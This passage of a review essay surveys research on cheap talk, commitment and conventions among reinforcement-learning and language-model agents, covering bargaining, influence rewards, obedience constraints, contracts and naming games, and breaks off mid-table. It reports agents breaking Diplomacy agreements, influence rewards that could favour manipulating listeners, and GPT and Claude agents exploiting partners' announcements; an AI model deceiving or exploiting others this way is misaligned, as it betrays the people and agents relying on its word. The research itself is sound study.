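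The learning method still matters, and it probably affects which agent ends up dominating and whether the other keeps accepting. Results can also vary widely with the training settings, as in ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), an unfinished attempt to reproduce the experiment. With both channels open, self-interested agents scored about 0.25 under one set of settings, but at least 0.80, and still improving, when the researchers reduced the bonuses that encourage agents to vary when they accept and what they propose. Even prosocial agents scored only about 0.83 with symbols alone, below the 0.90 or more that they reached with no channel. The project did not report a result for self-interested agents with symbols alone, so the re-run by Noukhovitch and colleagues is apparently the only check on the most disputed result. That check was not independent, because Angeliki Lazaridou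 was an author of both papers.

A learner that took account of its effect on the other agent might do better under the original rules. For example, B could refuse hidden proposals until A learned to reveal them. Cao and colleagues suggested trying LOLA, which anticipates the other agent's next learning step. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that when agents' interests partly conflict, ordinary learners tend to reach equilibria that leave both worse off than necessary. The paper's alternative method makes mutually beneficial actions more likely when the agents' past interaction has been positive, and it achieved high cooperation in several social dilemmas. Those results make the idea plausible, but they do not show that agents would start to use meaningless symbols honestly.

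Commitment alone does not explain the effect of the binding channel. Accepted proposals were binding in every condition of the original experiment, yet self-interested agents still did poorly when they could not see each other's proposals. Visibility made the difference because it let an agent refuse a greedy offer, which gave the other agent a reason to make a better one. But visibility might have achieved little if agents could change their proposals after acceptance. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Noukhovitch and colleagues tested proposals that were visible but not binding, which would have separated the two effects.

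## Social dilemmas with added incentives, sanctions or contracts

The bargaining agents could only make offers and send symbols, whereas agents in richer environments also move around, gather resources and affect one another's surroundings. Plain messages did little for self-interested agents there either, so between 2018 and 2023 researchers tried changing the agents' rewards, relying on agents to punish one another, and letting agents make binding agreements. Of these, only binding agreements are a commitment mechanism. Changing the rewards can make communication easier by removing part of the conflict that made messages unreliable.

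### Plain messages in two apple games

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five neural network agents in two social dilemmas. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects.

- In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if a nearby river is clean enough. An agent cannot pick apples while it is cleaning, so each would rather leave the cleaning to others.
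- In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby. Each agent gains by picking apples now, but if everyone does so the supply runs out.

Each agent sees only part of the map, so others could tell it something useful, such as whether apples have appeared while it was cleaning. At every step, each agent sends a symbol that all the others receive at the next step.

In the plain version, speakers learned which messages to send only from their own points. Much as in the bargaining experiments, the symbol a listener heard hardly affected which action it took.

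### Paying speakers for influence

Jaques and colleagues then gave speakers an extra reward for changing what listeners did. For one listener and one message m, the reward is

c = Σₐ p(a|m) · log₂[p(a|m) / p(a)]

Here p(a|m) is the probability that the listener takes act a after message m, and p(a) is the average of that probability over all the messages the speaker might have sent in the same situation. The program calculates p(a) by giving the listener's network the alternative messages and leaving everything else unchanged. Lowe and colleagues consider this kind of intervention more reliable than a correlation. The speaker's total influence reward is the sum over all listeners.

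Suppose a speaker sends messages A and B equally often. A listener goes to the river 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B, so it goes there half the time overall. Each message earns the speaker 0.9 · log₂(1.8) + 0.1 · log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. If the listener ignored the messages, they would earn the speaker nothing.

If the speaker sent A nine times out of ten, the listener would go to the river 82% of the time overall. Sending A would earn only 0.04 bits, because it would barely change what the listener usually does, while the rare B would earn 1.79. The speaker's average would fall to 0.21 bits, so it cannot increase its reward by always repeating one effective message. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between message and act in a given situation, so Jaques and colleagues were in effect rewarding speakers for transferring information.

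Agents with this reward learned faster than agents with plain messages and earned significantly more in total for most of training in both games. Jaques and colleagues present that comparison only as learning curves. Their final figures compare agents trained with several versions of the influence reward with standard agents that had no message channel, and with agents trained by an earlier method that penalised unequal rewards.

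| Training | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents, no messages | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Reward for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Reward for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| The same, with each agent predicting the others' actions | 392 | 588 |

In both games, agents rewarded for influencing others through actions earned more reward than those rewarded for influencing others through messages, so the message channel may explain little of the improvement. Agents could also communicate by moving. In one *Cleanup* run, an agent rewarded for influence learned to stand still unless it was going after an apple. When it moved, another agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own view. The versions also differ in other ways, including what the agents could observe, so the table does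 not isolate the effect of the message channel.

### Influence can harm the listener

The speaker's reward under this formula depends on how much the listener's behaviour changes, but not on whether the listener benefits. A speaker that sends a listener away from the apples receives the same reward as one that sends it towards them, if both change its behaviour by the same amount.

Jaques and colleagues accept that influence through actions may be uncooperative, but argue that influence through messages does not have this problem. Listeners can ignore messages, and training rewards them only for their own points, so they should respond only to messages that help them.

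This argument is good when the listener has finished learning and the speaker's code no longer changes, but weaker while both are learning. In the robot experiments, for example, receivers kept following blue light after it had stopped leading to food. A message can also help the listener and harm everyone else. In *Harvest*, a speaker could direct an agent to the last apples in an area, which would benefit that agent but might stop the apples from growing back.

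The evidence that listeners benefited from messages is correlational. Across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more by messages tended to earn more points, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. This could be because the messages were useful, or because some networks trained better than others, since a well-trained network might be better both at using messages and at picking apples.

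Another measure is how strongly messages are related to the listener's next action. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* counts such a relationship as evidence of positive listening. Jaques and colleagues found a strong relationship only at moments of above-average influence, which made up less than 10% of the steps. Choosing those moments makes a strong relationship likely, because the influence reward already measures how much the message changes the action.

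In *Cleanup*, the speakers also had little incentive to lie. Under the best training settings, the part of the network that chose messages was rewarded only for influence, not for apples. It was therefore not rewarded for sending the listener to any particular place, which removed much of the original conflict. In *Harvest*, speakers were still rewarded for apples, but influence had a weight of 4.8 against 1 for apples.

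Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents interact repeatedly, so a speaker that lied would lose influence over time. They warn that single encounters may not have the same result.

In a simpler test, one agent was stuck in a box, and another could either let it out or eat apples, which never ran out. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents with the added influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. This helped the trapped agent, but the reward was for having an effect on it, so in a game where the other agent started out free, the same reward might have favoured locking it in.

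### A limit on misleading advice

In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) restricted what the sender could learn to say instead of rewarding influence. Their main example is a professor who writes recommendation letters to an employer. One third of the students are strong and the rest are weak. The employer gets 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody, while the professor gets 1 for every student hired. The conflict is the same as the one between the prosecutor and the judge in the theory of persuasion.

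Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a share q of the weak ones. If the employer hires everyone he recommends, the average payoffs per student are:

- Professor: 1/3 + 2q/3
- Employer: 1/3 − 2q/3

The employer has a reason to trust the letters only if q is below 1/2. Above that, hiring nobody is better.

Lin and colleagues build this condition into training as an *obedience constraint*. In its general form, the constraint requires that the receiver do at least as well by responding to the message it gets as by acting as if it had received a different one. If the sender's messages seem to break the constraint, the program lowers the sender's training score. Here, the constraint keeps q at or below one half.

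Their sender also has an unusual learning rule, the *signalling gradient*. It adjusts the sender's parameters in proportion to

W · [∇ log φ(m|s) + ∇ log π(a|m)]

Here φ(m|s) is the probability that the sender sends message m in state s, and π(a|m) is the probability that the receiver responds with act a. W is the reward the sender expects from that act in that state. An ordinary rule uses only the φ term, which makes messages more likely if they led to high rewards. The π term accounts for how a small change in the message would change the receiver's response, so the sender needs access to the receiver's network during training.

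Lin and colleagues say the ordinary rule is biased because it leaves out the π term. This seems wrong as long as the receiver's network is fixed, since the ordinary rule already averages over the receiver's responses to each message. The extra term could still make the estimate less noisy.

In the letter game, the outcome depended on the constraint rather than the learning rule. The table gives the outcome each method approached and its theoretical payoffs. DIAL, an earlier method designed for cooperative agents, trains the sender on the receiver's reward.

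| Training method | Outcome | Professor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either learning rule, no constraint | Nobody is hired | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Either learning rule, with the constraint | Letters for all strong students and nearly half the weak ones | Nearly 0.67 | Just above 0 |

The agents invented their own code. In some runs the symbol 1 came to mean a strong student, and in others 0 did, but the employer always learned which one the professor was using.

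In a second game, the receiver moves around a grid looking for a green apple it cannot see. The sender can see the green apple but gains only when the receiver reaches a red one. Lin and colleagues report that the signalling gradient was essential in this game, where each message affects a series of moves. They also found that the sender did worse when the receiver could see more.

### Does the constraint amount to commitment?

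Lin and colleagues describe their messages as pure cheap talk and say their approach drops the usual assumption that the sender commits to a policy in advance. The messages have the formal properties of cheap talk, but the sender is not free to use them however it chooses.

If the employer trusts the letters, the professor can raise his payoff from nearly 0.67 to 1 by recommending everyone. The constraint stops him from learning to do this. Agents learning with the constraint reached the outcome that theory predicts for a sender who can commit, while those learning without it ended up in the cheap-talk equilibrium, where nobody is hired. The constraint therefore substitutes for commitment, although the agents never agreed to it.

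The researchers could also make the professor more honest by penalising violations more heavily or by requiring the employer to gain by a wider margin. With high enough settings he became very honest, which moves both payoffs towards 0.33. So the researchers' settings, rather than bargaining between the agents, largely determined who benefited from the code.

A self-interested sender might show similar restraint to protect its credibility. Lin and colleagues suggest that trust can develop in reinforcement learning because the agents interact repeatedly. But their unconstrained senders also interacted repeatedly with the same receivers during training and did not learn restraint.

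A good test would be to drop the constraint after training and let both agents keep learning. If the professor started recommending everyone, the code would not be a stable convention. Lin and colleagues expect the trained sender to later persuade other rational receivers. If the sender has stopped learning by then, it is in effect committed to its final policy.

### Agreements that agents can break

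The board game Diplomacy is well suited to studying broken promises because its rules don't make players keep their word. Seven players compete for control of Europe by negotiating, writing their moves in secret and revealing them simultaneously. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, gave artificial players algorithms for negotiating joint plans. These players outperformed players that could not make agreements.

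They were also vulnerable to players that made agreements and then broke them. Theory would predict this when a promise is not self-committing. A partner that relies on the agreed plan may leave itself open to attack, and can do nothing about it once the moves are written.

Kramár and colleagues found that deviators had a much smaller advantage when other players tended to punish them, and concluded that punishment helps keep communication mostly truthful. Unlike the letter writer's training penalty, this punishment comes from the other players during the game.

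Punishment by a whole group can work when one victim's revenge would not. Suppose a player gains 4 by breaking an agreement, and each of the other six players can give up 0.2 of its own payoff to reduce the deviator's by 1. If only the victim punishes, the deviator is still 3 ahead, but if all six do, the deviator ends up 2 behind.

But each punisher would do better by leaving the punishment to the others. If one of the six held back, it would save 0.2 and the deviator would still be 1 behind. Kramár and colleagues' players avoid this problem because they are inclined to punish, so the solution also depends partly on the agents' preferences. Purely self-interested players would need another reason to punish, such as expecting future partners to notice.

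The opportunity to punish is not enough alone. In the apple games of Jaques and colleagues, any agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points, but standard agents still did poorly. Fines discourage selfish behaviour only if agents use them mainly in response to it, and agents have to learn to do that too.

### Contracts that transfer reward

A formal contract avoids the problem of broken agreements because the program enforces it automatically. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested contracts that transfer reward between agents, depending on what they do and the situation they are in. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. The agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes their rewards.

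Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector has to pay the other player 1.5:

| Choices | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

As with the penalty in Susan and Roberto's contract, cooperation is now better whatever the other player does, and both players gain by signing. But here a defector pays the other player, so the two payments cancel out if both defect.

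Earlier researchers had let agents commit to actions instead of payments. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that this would not help in *Cleanup*, because an agent gains nothing by committing to clean while others eat. A payment for each piece of waste it removes would give it a reason to clean. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) adds that contracts about actions can be laborious to write, since agents may have to specify what they would do in every situation.

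Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. The theorem assumes that all agents can see the full state of the game, so it does not cover the recommendation letters or the bargaining over private values.

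The other agents may get no share of the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the proposer could demand a payment of 1 for signing. Both would then cooperate, but the other player would end up with −2, the same as without a contract, and the proposer would get 0. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers limit the size of transfers for fairness, though this may reduce total reward.

The theorem also requires that only one agent can make proposals. If several can, an agent may gain by steering the game towards a situation in which it would do well without a contract. It can then demand more when another agent proposes one, and the total reward may fall.

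Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight neural network agents. In their n-player prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets n if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Groups with contracts reached full cooperation at every size, whereas agents trained separately without contracts ended up defecting. With eight agents, the total payoff is 64 if all cooperate and 8 if all defect.

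Contracts were harder to learn in *Cleanup* with four or eight agents. An agent can't tell what a contract is worth until it knows how others will behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore spent most of the training on randomly chosen contracts, then let the agents learn which ones to propose and accept. In the more complex games, this method almost always earned at least as much total reward as training one program to control all the agents. The exception was *Harvest* with two agents, where there were enough apples for both and agents trained separately did best.

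### Which comparisons isolate commitment

| Study | What the comparison changes | Kind of addition |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Whether speakers also get a reward for influence | Changed preferences |
| Kramár and colleagues | Whether players punish those who break agreements | Punishment |
| Lin and colleagues | Whether training penalises advice that is not worth following | Commitment in effect, imposed from outside |
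| Christoffersen and colleagues | Whether agents can fix payments before acting | Commitment |

For messages about private information, the letter game comes closest to isolating the effect of commitment, because the constraint on the sender can be added or removed while the game, the message channel and the learning rule stay the same. It shows what happens when a sender cannot exploit a receiver's trust, but not that self-interested agents would accept such a limit on their own messages.

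For actions, the most useful comparison is between contracts and *gifts*, both tested by Christoffersen and colleagues. Gifts let agents voluntarily transfer some of their reward, up to the same limit as under a contract in nearly every game. But an agent that has already benefited from another's cooperation has no selfish reason to give up reward in return. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that could give gifts ended up defecting, just like agents that couldn't. Contracts therefore helped by fixing the transfer in advance, not just by allowing it.

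The comparison is less clean in *Cleanup*, because the researchers wrote contracts that specifically rewarded removing waste, while agents with gifts had to discover for themselves which behaviour to reward. Garrido-Merchán treats moving first and writing the payoff rules as separate ways to influence a game, and a formal contract combines the two.

Christoffersen and colleagues did not give their agents a channel for cheap talk, so their results do not show how much commitment adds to talk. Researchers could test this by letting two groups of agents make and accept the same proposals, such as "I will pay you for every piece of waste you remove". In one group the program would make the payment automatically, and in the other the proposer could decide afterwards whether to pay.

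## Shared conventions and steadier play among language-model agents

A large language model has already learned human language before it interacts with another agent. In most experiments, its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then stay fixed. Researchers add a record of recent rounds to the model's prompt, and its behaviour changes only because the prompt changes.

The model is therefore a fixed rule for turning a history into a choice, so whatever the agents had settled on would be lost if the history were erased. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) applies this idea directly by replacing each model with a table of its choice probabilities for every memory it could have.

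Agents that already share a language have little reason to invent a code, but they can develop conventions about which familiar word to use or which act to play. A few designs take ordinary language away. In the Cat & Dog game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), one agent sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light bulb for another agent, who has to guess the animal. This is close to Lewis's game, and the players' interests are just as fully aligned.

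### A naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on conventions among language models. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population. Each agent chooses a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions but does not mention the population.

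The letters don't stand for anything. The game has no hidden state, so it has no sender or receiver. It is more like Susan and Roberto choosing among equally good restaurants. The experiment can show whether language models settle on an arbitrary regularity, but because both players always get the same payoff, it can't show whether that regularity would survive a conflict of interest.

Language-model agents quickly settle on a shared convention. With 24 agents choosing from ten letters, populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on one letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did those choosing from all 26 letters.

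In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match in their first interaction and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. These two habits alone could not produce a convention, because if a Q agent met an M agent and both switched, each letter would be as common as before. Agreement across the population must come mostly from how agents respond to longer histories.

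### Favourite letters and committed minorities

All the letters were equally good under the payoffs, but some became the convention much more often than others. The models may be biased towards certain letters. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly picked A from the start, and every population ended up using it.

But favourites also emerged where agents had shown no initial preference. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. By their third interaction, they chose it 56.3% of the time on average. Flint Ashery and colleagues trace this to an asymmetry in how the model responds to mixed histories:

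| First interaction | Second interaction | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M, 85% of the time |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q, 45% of the time |

The histories are mirror images, so an unbiased agent would have the same percentage in both rows. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias, because testing an agent alone with an empty memory does not reveal it. The bias still comes from the individual model, and testing one agent with the right histories would reveal it.

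The bias affects how firmly a convention holds. Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in complete agreement on one letter, then added a *committed minority* of agents that always chose the other. These agents were committed only in that they never changed their choice, without having announced it or bound themselves to it. If the minority was large enough, everyone else switched.

The size needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population started with. In the Llama 3 populations, which had 48 agents, 2% is a single agent. Llama 3.1 populations that started on their less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. The two conventions were therefore not equally secure among these agents, although each letter is a strict equilibrium under the payoffs and equilibrium theory makes no distinction between them.

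### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that language models were trained on text about coordination games. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that play would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing published results.

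Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the game appeared to the models to involve only one partner, and that the advice to stick with the first success would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. They added that a memorised script would not determine which letter agents chose, or lead them to abandon an established one when a minority kept using another.

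The reply is convincing about how the agents reached agreement. It does not show that they worked out for themselves that agreement was the goal, but this was already clear from the prompt, which rewarded matches, and human players also know that the aim of a coordination game is to coordinate.

A more damaging possibility is that the agents agree because they are copies of one model and tend to pick the same thing. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with twelve open models, most of them much smaller than those of Flint Ashery and colleagues. Ten of the twelve formed conventions, six of them within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which his test could detect one. Agents choosing at random would have matched one time in ten, but for the five of these six models with detailed records, the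 agents matched in every one of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list.

Bin Tareaf first concluded that nothing was emerging, but he had shown every agent the same list in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to converge, still far fewer than the 2,076 that a standard mathematical model of the game typically takes. They settled on the same name as before. So the agents did have to adjust to one another, but much of their agreement came from a shared preference for certain names.

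This is less of a problem for the original experiment, which shuffled the letters at every interaction and left A out of the main list. But the dispute shows how easily a population of identical models can look as if it has negotiated a convention. A mixture of different models would be a harder test.

### Whose interests?

Agreement can arise even without incentives. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), GPT-4o agents played a naming game with no rewards, and their choices still moved towards a shared name. But a convention also requires each party to prefer following it, and agents that merely copy what they have recently seen may have no such preference. *Behavior Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure what agents expect of one another, because different social processes can produce identical behaviour.

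The problem becomes more serious when interests are supposed to conflict. The earlier neural-network agents learned through training to earn reward, whereas a language model's points are only words in a prompt. Bin Tareaf tested whether such points matter by having agents accept or refuse a share of 100 points. In one version, refusing earned 40 points, so an agent maximising its points should have refused anything lower. Only one of the twelve models, the only one with special training in reasoning, used 40 as its cutoff. Another accepted every offer, even one of 10 points.

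Two language-model agents may not have conflicting aims even when the payoff table puts them in conflict. If they cooperate, talk may have overcome the temptation to defect, or there may have been little temptation to begin with.

### Cheap talk in four repeated games

Lorè and colleagues tested whether talking makes agents' behaviour steadier, using games that range from strong conflict to no conflict. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Each pair was two copies of the same model, which played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. In half the pairs, each agent wrote a one-sentence message before every round, and the program revealed both messages before either agent acted.

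The researchers described each game in six ways, for example as a business deal, a team project or a matter of international relations. They ran 100 pairs with talk and 100 without for every combination of model, game and description, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

They measure instability by the *switching rate*, the share of rounds after the first in which an agent changes its act from the previous round. In the table, payoffs for A against B list the A player first, and switching rates are averages over the four models.

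| Game | Both choose A | A against B | Both choose B | Switching without talk | Switching with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 69% | 23% |
| Snowdrift | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 0, 0 | 74% | 22% |
| Stag hunt | 5, 5 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 54% | 15% |
| Harmony | 5, 5 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 58% | 15% |

In Snowdrift, each player prefers B when the other chooses A, but does worst if both choose B. In Harmony, A is better whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma. The stag hunt has the same structure as Aumann's, since a player who chooses B earns more when the other chooses A than when both choose B.

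Overall, switching fell from 63.8% to 18.9% with talk. Lorè and colleagues compared talk with silence separately for each of the 96 combinations of model, game and description. Talk made play steadier in 71 of them and less steady in five, with no clear difference in the other 20. All five reversals involved Falcon or Gemma, in games the prompt described as social or team situations.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A is cooperation, and the results for each model were:

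| Model | Switching, silent / talking | Cooperation, silent / talking | Points per round, silent / talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85% / 13% | 44% / 91% | 1.98 / 2.87 |
| Granite | 95% / 24% | 48% / 76% | 2.17 / 2.63 |
| Falcon | 52% / 36% | 70% / 80% | 2.61 / 2.74 |
| Gemma | 44% / 22% | 72% / 82% | 2.58 / 2.72 |

Both agents cooperated in 72% of rounds with talk and 42% without. Both defected in 8% of rounds with talk and 25% without. The agents gained from talking even though nothing bound them to what they said.

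### What the average hides

Most of the overall fall in switching rates came from Qwen and Granite, whose rates dropped by 83 and 74 percentage points. The rates for Gemma and Falcon dropped by only 15 and 8 points, which took their average from about 34% to 23%. Fewer than half of the 48 comparisons for Gemma and Falcon showed a clear improvement.

Switching rates could fall so far for Qwen and Granite because, without talk, these agents switched between A and B over 90% of the time. An agent that tossed a coin would switch only half the time, so this cannot be random indecision. Conflict doesn't explain it either, because in Harmony, where each agent always does better with A, both Qwen agents alternated through the whole game in 591 of 600 silent pairs.

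In about three quarters of those 591 pairs, the agents chose A together and then B together, earning 5 and then 0 when they could have earned 5 each time, so they were not taking turns for each other's benefit. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to avoid repeating their last choice, but did not test this by changing how the prompt presents earlier rounds. If that is the cause, much of the improvement from communication came from correcting a quirk in how two small models continue a list.

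The switching rate is also a questionable measure of stability. It is zero for a pair that defects in every round and 100% for a pair that takes strict turns, even though turn-taking can be a good convention. In Snowdrift, two agents that took turns choosing B would each average 3 points, the same as if both always chose A. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report separately that the action agents repeated was usually A.

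That shift towards A is itself ambiguous. In every game, A is also the act that gives the highest total if both agents choose it, so a tendency to cooperate would look the same as a bias towards the label. Small changes in presentation can greatly affect such models' choices. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two acts in a prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. A bias towards the label cannot explain why Qwen and Granite alternated without talk, but it could explain part of what they did once they stopped alternating.

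The games were repeated, and with these payoffs cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium whenever the discount factor is at least ½. The results therefore don't contradict the theory that a promise to cooperate has no effect in a single game.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, instead measured how far the average cooperation rate strayed from a smooth curve over successive rounds. Talk usually made the average smoother in the prisoner's dilemma. However, the average can also look smooth when individual agents alternate out of step with one another, so the switching rate is a better measure.

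### Would any text have done?

Lorè and colleagues tested whether the messages steadied the agents only by adding text to the prompt. They took recorded games in which the agents had talked, kept each game's history, replaced the latest message, and read off the probability that the model would choose A. From these probabilities they calculated *expected switching*, the chance that the model's choice changes from one round to the next. If the probability of A is 0.9 in one round and 0.8 in the next, that chance is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%.

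One replacement was a dummy message stating irrelevant facts, such as that the sky is blue. The table gives the fall in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative number means the text made the agent less steady.

| Latest text in the prompt | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Dummy text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
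| Dummy text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Only Qwen played clearly more steadily with a real message than with unrelated text. Falcon did about as well with facts about the sky as with its partner's real messages. When both kinds of text appeared under the partner's name, every model did better with real messages, but mainly because the unrelated text did harm in that condition, perhaps because an irrelevant answer to a question about strategy seemed like a bad sign.

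The replay cannot explain why talk affected Granite so much, since Granite's latest messages made almost no difference. It changes one message in a game already under way, so it misses any effect that builds up over several rounds. A more direct test would let pairs play all ten rounds with only dummy text. If Granite stopped alternating in that test too, strategic communication would not be the explanation.

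A second experiment shows that the models did respond to the meaning of messages. Lorè and colleagues gave agents a standard message in which the partner said it would either seek mutual benefit or put its own score first, and they also varied the partner's choice in the previous round. Compared with the friendly message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points when the partner had just chosen A and lowered it by 24 points when the partner had just chosen B. A plausible reading is that agents are steadier when a partner's words fit its recent conduct, though the researchers do not call the combinations consistent or inconsistent.

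In the last experiment, the researchers altered the internal representations of Qwen and Falcon during the prisoner's dilemma. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated the average difference between these numbers after friendly messages and after selfish ones. They then removed that component from one layer whenever an agent chose an act, but did not alter its messages.

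Removing it from early layers had no clear effect, but removing it at layer 22 of 28 raised Qwen's switching rate from 6% to 70%. The agents had gone back to alternating. They usually made each choice with high confidence, so they weren't choosing at random.

So a component in the later layers that differs between friendly and selfish messages helps keep play steady. But Lorè and colleagues did not remove random components of the same kind for comparison, so general damage to the layer might have a similar effect. The friendly and selfish messages also favour different acts, so the component may represent little more than a preference for A or B.

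### Steady acts and stable meanings

Even if talk makes agents repeat their acts, their messages may not have a stable meaning. An agent that promises to cooperate in every round and always defects has a switching rate of zero, but its messages carry no information about its acts. Another agent that alternates between cooperation and defection, and truthfully announces each act in advance, has a switching rate of 100%, but its messages carry a full bit of information and mean the same thing throughout.

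For language-model agents, the literal meaning of "I will cooperate" comes from human language and is unlikely to change in ten rounds. But how well the sentence predicts the speaker's actions can change, and so can whether the listener acts on it. Researchers can't tell from the switching rate whether a convention of honest announcements has formed. They would have to compare each message with the action that followed, then check whether an agent could gain by breaking its word.

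Models may also differ in how they treat the same announcement. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Llama agents adjusted to others' announcements as if they were commitments, and GPT and Claude agents exploited this.

### When each agent prefers a different convention

The battle of the sexes is a better test of conflict over conventions. When the game is repeated, players can share the gains by taking turns. People sometimes discover this without being told. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which players wanted to avoid each other while competing for the larger of two rewards. They took turns more often when each could see where the other was heading.

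Early language models were poor at coordinating. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option and did not learn to alternate, even when its partner did. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), social chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason about the other player before it chooses, significantly improved coordination.

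Model size alone does not seem to solve the problem. In *FAIRGAME*'s (2025) repeated games, where agents could not talk, Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the last round and GPT-4o coordinated moderately well. Llama 3.1 remained largely uncoordinated despite having 405 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the models Lorè and colleagues used.

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) added communication by having two copies of GPT-4o or of Llama 4 Maverick exchange a message before each round. If both players chose one option, the first received 10 and the second 7. If both chose the other, these payoffs were reversed, and if their choices differed, both received nothing. The prompts told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, and the researchers ran the games in English, Arabic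 and Vietnamese.

Talk did not help over ten rounds. GPT-4o agents improved markedly in silence, but when they could talk they improved only slightly and coordinated less overall. Llama agents improved a little in silence and got slightly worse with talk. This is surprising because, in theory, a round of simultaneous announcements should help players like Pat and Chris meet more often. The agents might have argued for their own favourites, or each might have given way to the other, and either would lead to a mismatch.

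The results varied widely between languages, and the margins of error were large, with only ten runs of each configuration. They are still a reason not to generalise from smaller models. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk made Llama 4 more cooperative in English and Arabic but less so in Vietnamese, while GPT-4o generally became slightly less cooperative in all three languages.

These models are no longer the strongest available, and Lorè and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models or to those trained to reason. A naming game could test the conflict more directly if half the population earned more from one letter and the other half from another. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest unequal payoffs as a next step, but in their experiment every agent earned the same whichever letter the population settled on.

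## Promises, lies and bargaining among language-model agents

Four studies from 2026 test whether language-model agents keep their word when lying can benefit them. The studies compare what the agents said with what they did or knew.

### Assigned promises in single games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games:

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
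|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8, and the diners split the bill equally |
| Public goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | Players keep the rest and share the pool equally after it grows by half |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, but all get 0 if the total exceeds three per player |
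| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice one's own |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0; the others get 1 if someone volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
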